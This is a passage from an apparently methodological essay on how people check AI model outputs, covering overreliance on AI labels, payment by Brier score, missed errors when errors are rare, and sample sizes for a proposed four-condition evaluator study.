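| Accepted the AI's label, AI better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's label, both about equal | 49% | 18% | 32% |
| Accepted the AI's label, people better than AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

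Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often, but acceptance fell most on the photographs where the AI was better than people. Some participants also collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the photograph and then entering the label the AI had just shown them. With a bonus on every photograph, 45% of answers fitted this pattern, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of those matches must have been honest, because a participant who solved the photograph correctly would give the same label as a correct AI, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's label for the money. A supervisor who pays for independent answers should therefore hide the model's answer until the evaluator has given hers.

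Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, but a one-point gain with 60 people per group is weak evidence. They report a difference of 0.087 standard deviations with a t-statistic of 5.0, where about 2 is enough for significance. If each participant counts once, this difference gives a t-statistic of about 0.5, and reaching 5.0 would take more than 6,000 people per group. The fall in acceptance is large enough to remain significant after this correction.

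### Paying for honest probabilities

A developer who has correct answers for some items can pay evaluators according to the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose an evaluator believes that an answer is right with probability q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only if she states what she believes.

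However, the penalty for small lies is tiny. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a version in which a better score raises the chance of winning $8. Someone who thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true has an 84% chance of winning if she says so, an 83% chance if she says 70%, and an 80% chance if she says 60%. Understating her belief by ten points costs her about eight cents on average.

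An evaluator who is 80% confident in a statement may also be tempted to understate her confidence. Saying 70% instead of 80% cuts her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the statement is true, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is false. Danz and colleagues told students the true probability of an event, so the students knew what an honest report would be. Students who saw the detailed payoffs gave more false reports than those who didn't, and their reports shifted towards 50%. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), puts the error rate with full information above 40%. A later reanalysis, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirms the shift towards 50%.

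In a study of evaluators, this shift could make overconfident people look better calibrated even though their judgement hadn't improved. It could also hide a real difference between groups. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, they found the original gap in confidence between men and women only when participants didn't see the payoffs.

It is probably safest to tell evaluators that they will earn the most by reporting honest probabilities, without showing them a payoff table. Payment may not be necessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

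### When errors are rare

Many of the experiments described so far used models that were wrong a quarter or half of the time. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but an evaluator who does well in such a test may do badly with a more accurate model.

In this invented example, an evaluator reviews 1,000 outputs from each of two models. She catches 80% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the right ones, whichever model produced them.

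| | 50% of outputs wrong | 5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 89% | 30% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 18% | 1% |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Deference baseline | 50% | 95% |

With the weaker model, nearly nine in ten of the evaluator's rejections are correct, and she beats the deference baseline by 35 points. With the better model, her skill is the same, but seven in ten of her rejections are mistakes and she falls 5.5 points below the baseline.

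If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and f the share of right outputs she rejects, her accuracy minus the baseline is

ce − f(1 − e)

This is positive only if e is greater than f/(c + f), which is 11% here. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study lost points by hesitating, and the same hesitation would lose them more points with a model that was right 19 times out of 20.

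She may still be worth employing to check the better model. She catches 40 errors but wrongly rejects 95 correct outputs, so her review does more good than harm if letting an error through is at least 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct output. If a specialist who never errs rechecks all of her 135 rejections, only the ten errors she missed remain, and accuracy rises to 99%. The specialist does 3.4 rechecks for each error found, compared with 1.1 for the weaker model.

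### How rare errors change the evaluator

The example assumes that the evaluator catches rare and common errors equally well, but people tend to miss things more often when they rarely find them. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, laboratory search tasks usually contain a target half the time, while breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

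Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the difference with radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work. During that time, about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12%.

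The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists knew they were in a study during the laboratory session. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Similar results from controlled experiments also make rarity a likely cause.

Adding evaluators doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Voting helps only if each voter is usually right. If three evaluators each independently have a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 35% of the time.

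Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Participants judged unlabelled cells, a fifth of which were cancerous. They also judged cells with known labels and learned after each one whether they had been right. When a fifth of these feedback cells were cancerous too, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half of the feedback cells were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

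Asking for probabilities also helped. In groups whose feedback included few cancerous cells, the combined yes/no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. When participants gave probabilities instead, the researchers used the feedback cells to correct each person's probabilities and then the nine-person average. This reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individual probabilities raised individuals' miss rate to around 60%.

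A supervisor of people who check a model's answers could likewise give them feedback on a set of answers whose correctness is already known, half of them wrong, while the rest of their work contains few errors. Nobody in these experiments judged written answers, so the supervisor would have to test whether the method works on such answers, and whether catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms.

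### When is a wrong verdict a mistake?

Suppose an evaluator knows no medicine but knows that the model answers medical questions correctly 80% of the time. She will score best on average by accepting every answer. But she will then accept every wrong answer too, which counts as complete overreliance.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge people's decisions against the best response to the information they had. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain hasn't decided badly if the day stays dry. For a best response to exist, participants must know their options, what could turn out to be true and how the researchers will score their choices. They also need enough information to work out how likely each possibility is. Without this, Hullman and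 colleagues say, researchers can't call a poor result bias, because even a rational participant couldn't have known what to do.

In one of their examples, people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. They know the AI is right 80% of the time and see a confidence figure for each prediction, but they don't know how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. If people who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, researchers running the study might report that explanations cause overreliance. But participants couldn't calculate the chance of a delay, so nobody can say which predictions they should have rejected.

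Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven clearly paid and scored participants by the same rule. Using different rules is a problem because someone paid for overall accuracy may sensibly accept doubtful answers, then look careless to a researcher who counts only missed errors.

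One can object that real overseers lack this information too. A doctor rarely knows a model's error rate on patients like hers, and no one gives her a formula for weighing a missed bleed against an unnecessary test. If an experiment gives participants both, their task may be easier than hers.

Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving information out doesn't recreate the doctor's situation. She has her own goals and experience, while participants who don't know the rules will each guess what the researcher wants. They accept that a randomised experiment can show that one form of assistance leads to more accurate decisions than another, even if participants didn't have enough information. But they object to calling the less accurate decisions biased.

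This reply seems right, and supervisors can still learn most of what they need. A hospital that wants to know which review form catches more errors can compare the forms directly. It needs a best-response benchmark only to find out whether its reviewers reason badly or lack information, because training them to weigh evidence would help only with bad reasoning. If it suspects they lack information, it can tell half of them the model's error rate and see whether their decisions improve.

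### How many judgements a study needs

A five-point difference in accuracy is large enough to matter but hard to detect. By the standard formula, comparing accuracies p₁ and p₂ takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements in each group. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For accuracies of 75% and 80%, n is about 1,090.

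The formula assumes independent judgements, but one person's judgements all depend on her knowledge, habits and mood. If she knows a lot about medicines, she will probably get many questions right, so her twentieth judgement adds less information than a new person's first. If m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.1.

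| Judgements per person | People per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 20 | 158 | 3,160 |
| 50 | 129 | 6,430 |
| 200 | 114 | 22,800 |

The study needs at least 109 people per group, however many judgements each person makes. Using few questions causes a similar problem, because if everyone judges the same dozen answers, one unusually tricky answer can create a difference that wouldn't appear with other questions.

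Comparing the share of errors caught takes far more data, because only the wrong outputs count. To detect a difference between a group that catches 75% of errors and one that catches 80%, researchers need about 1,090 wrong outputs per group. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, they need nearly 22,000 outputs, before allowing for repeated judgements.

Estimating calibration also takes many judgements. To estimate the share of correct judgements to within five percentage points, researchers need about 250 judgements in a confidence band where 80% are correct and almost 400 in one where half are correct. Five bands therefore take well over 1,000 independent judgements. Small samples also make people look miscalibrated. With only 20 judgements in a band where 80% should be correct, chance alone puts the observed share an average of about 7 points away from 80%. Researchers therefore shouldn't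 compare the calibration errors of two groups that made very different numbers of judgements.

### A study that compares the four tasks

None of the experiments described here compared all four tasks on the same items. A researcher could do so with 200 yes/no questions about medicines, each with a model's answer that pharmacists have already checked. If 40 of the answers were wrong, she could divide the questions into ten sets of 20, each with four wrong answers, and randomly assign every participant to one set and one of four conditions.

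| Condition | What the evaluator does after reading the model's answer and before giving a verdict |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Nothing further |
| Verdict rationale | Writes her reasons for accepting or rejecting the answer |
| Decision explanation | Writes why she thinks the model gave that answer |
| Prediction | Predicts the model's answer to an altered question, such as the one about paracetamol |

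The prediction group does counterfactual rather than forward simulation so that everyone sees the model's answer at the same point. In forward simulation, that group would think about the question before seeing the answer, and the researcher couldn't tell whether a difference came from predicting or from seeing the answer later. The model's answer should change for half of the altered questions. Participants don't learn whether their predictions were right until the end, because feedback would teach them about the model.

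All evaluators spend three minutes on each question, since those who have to write would otherwise also spend longer thinking. They accept or reject the answer and state the probability that it is right. They earn a fixed payment and a bonus based on the Brier score of that probability. They earn nothing extra for predictions or written texts, because a second bonus would give some groups more reason to work than others.

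The researcher tells evaluators that the model is right on 80% of the questions and that both kinds of mistake count equally. A group that scores reliably below the 80% deference baseline has therefore used its information less well than it could have. The researcher can also use the evaluators' stated probabilities to see what would happen if the mistakes were weighted differently. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, evaluators should accept only answers they think are at least 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be right.

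With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, detecting a five-point difference requires 158 people per group. Comparing three groups with the verdict-only group increases the risk of a false positive, and correcting for this raises the requirement to about 210 people per group, or 840 in all. Each group would then judge 840 wrong answers, which is enough to detect a difference of about nine points in the share of errors caught, but not five.

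The researcher should report errors caught separately from right answers rejected. If people who write decision explanations accept more wrong answers than the verdict-only group, that would be the first direct support for the worry that explaining a model's decision makes people believe it. If they also accept more right answers, they have probably become more trusting in general. If the prediction group predicts the altered answers well but catches no more errors, it has learned about the model without getting better at checking it.

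The most successful condition would then need a second test against the verdict-only condition, with a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Each participant would have to judge 100 answers, spread over several days, to see only five errors.
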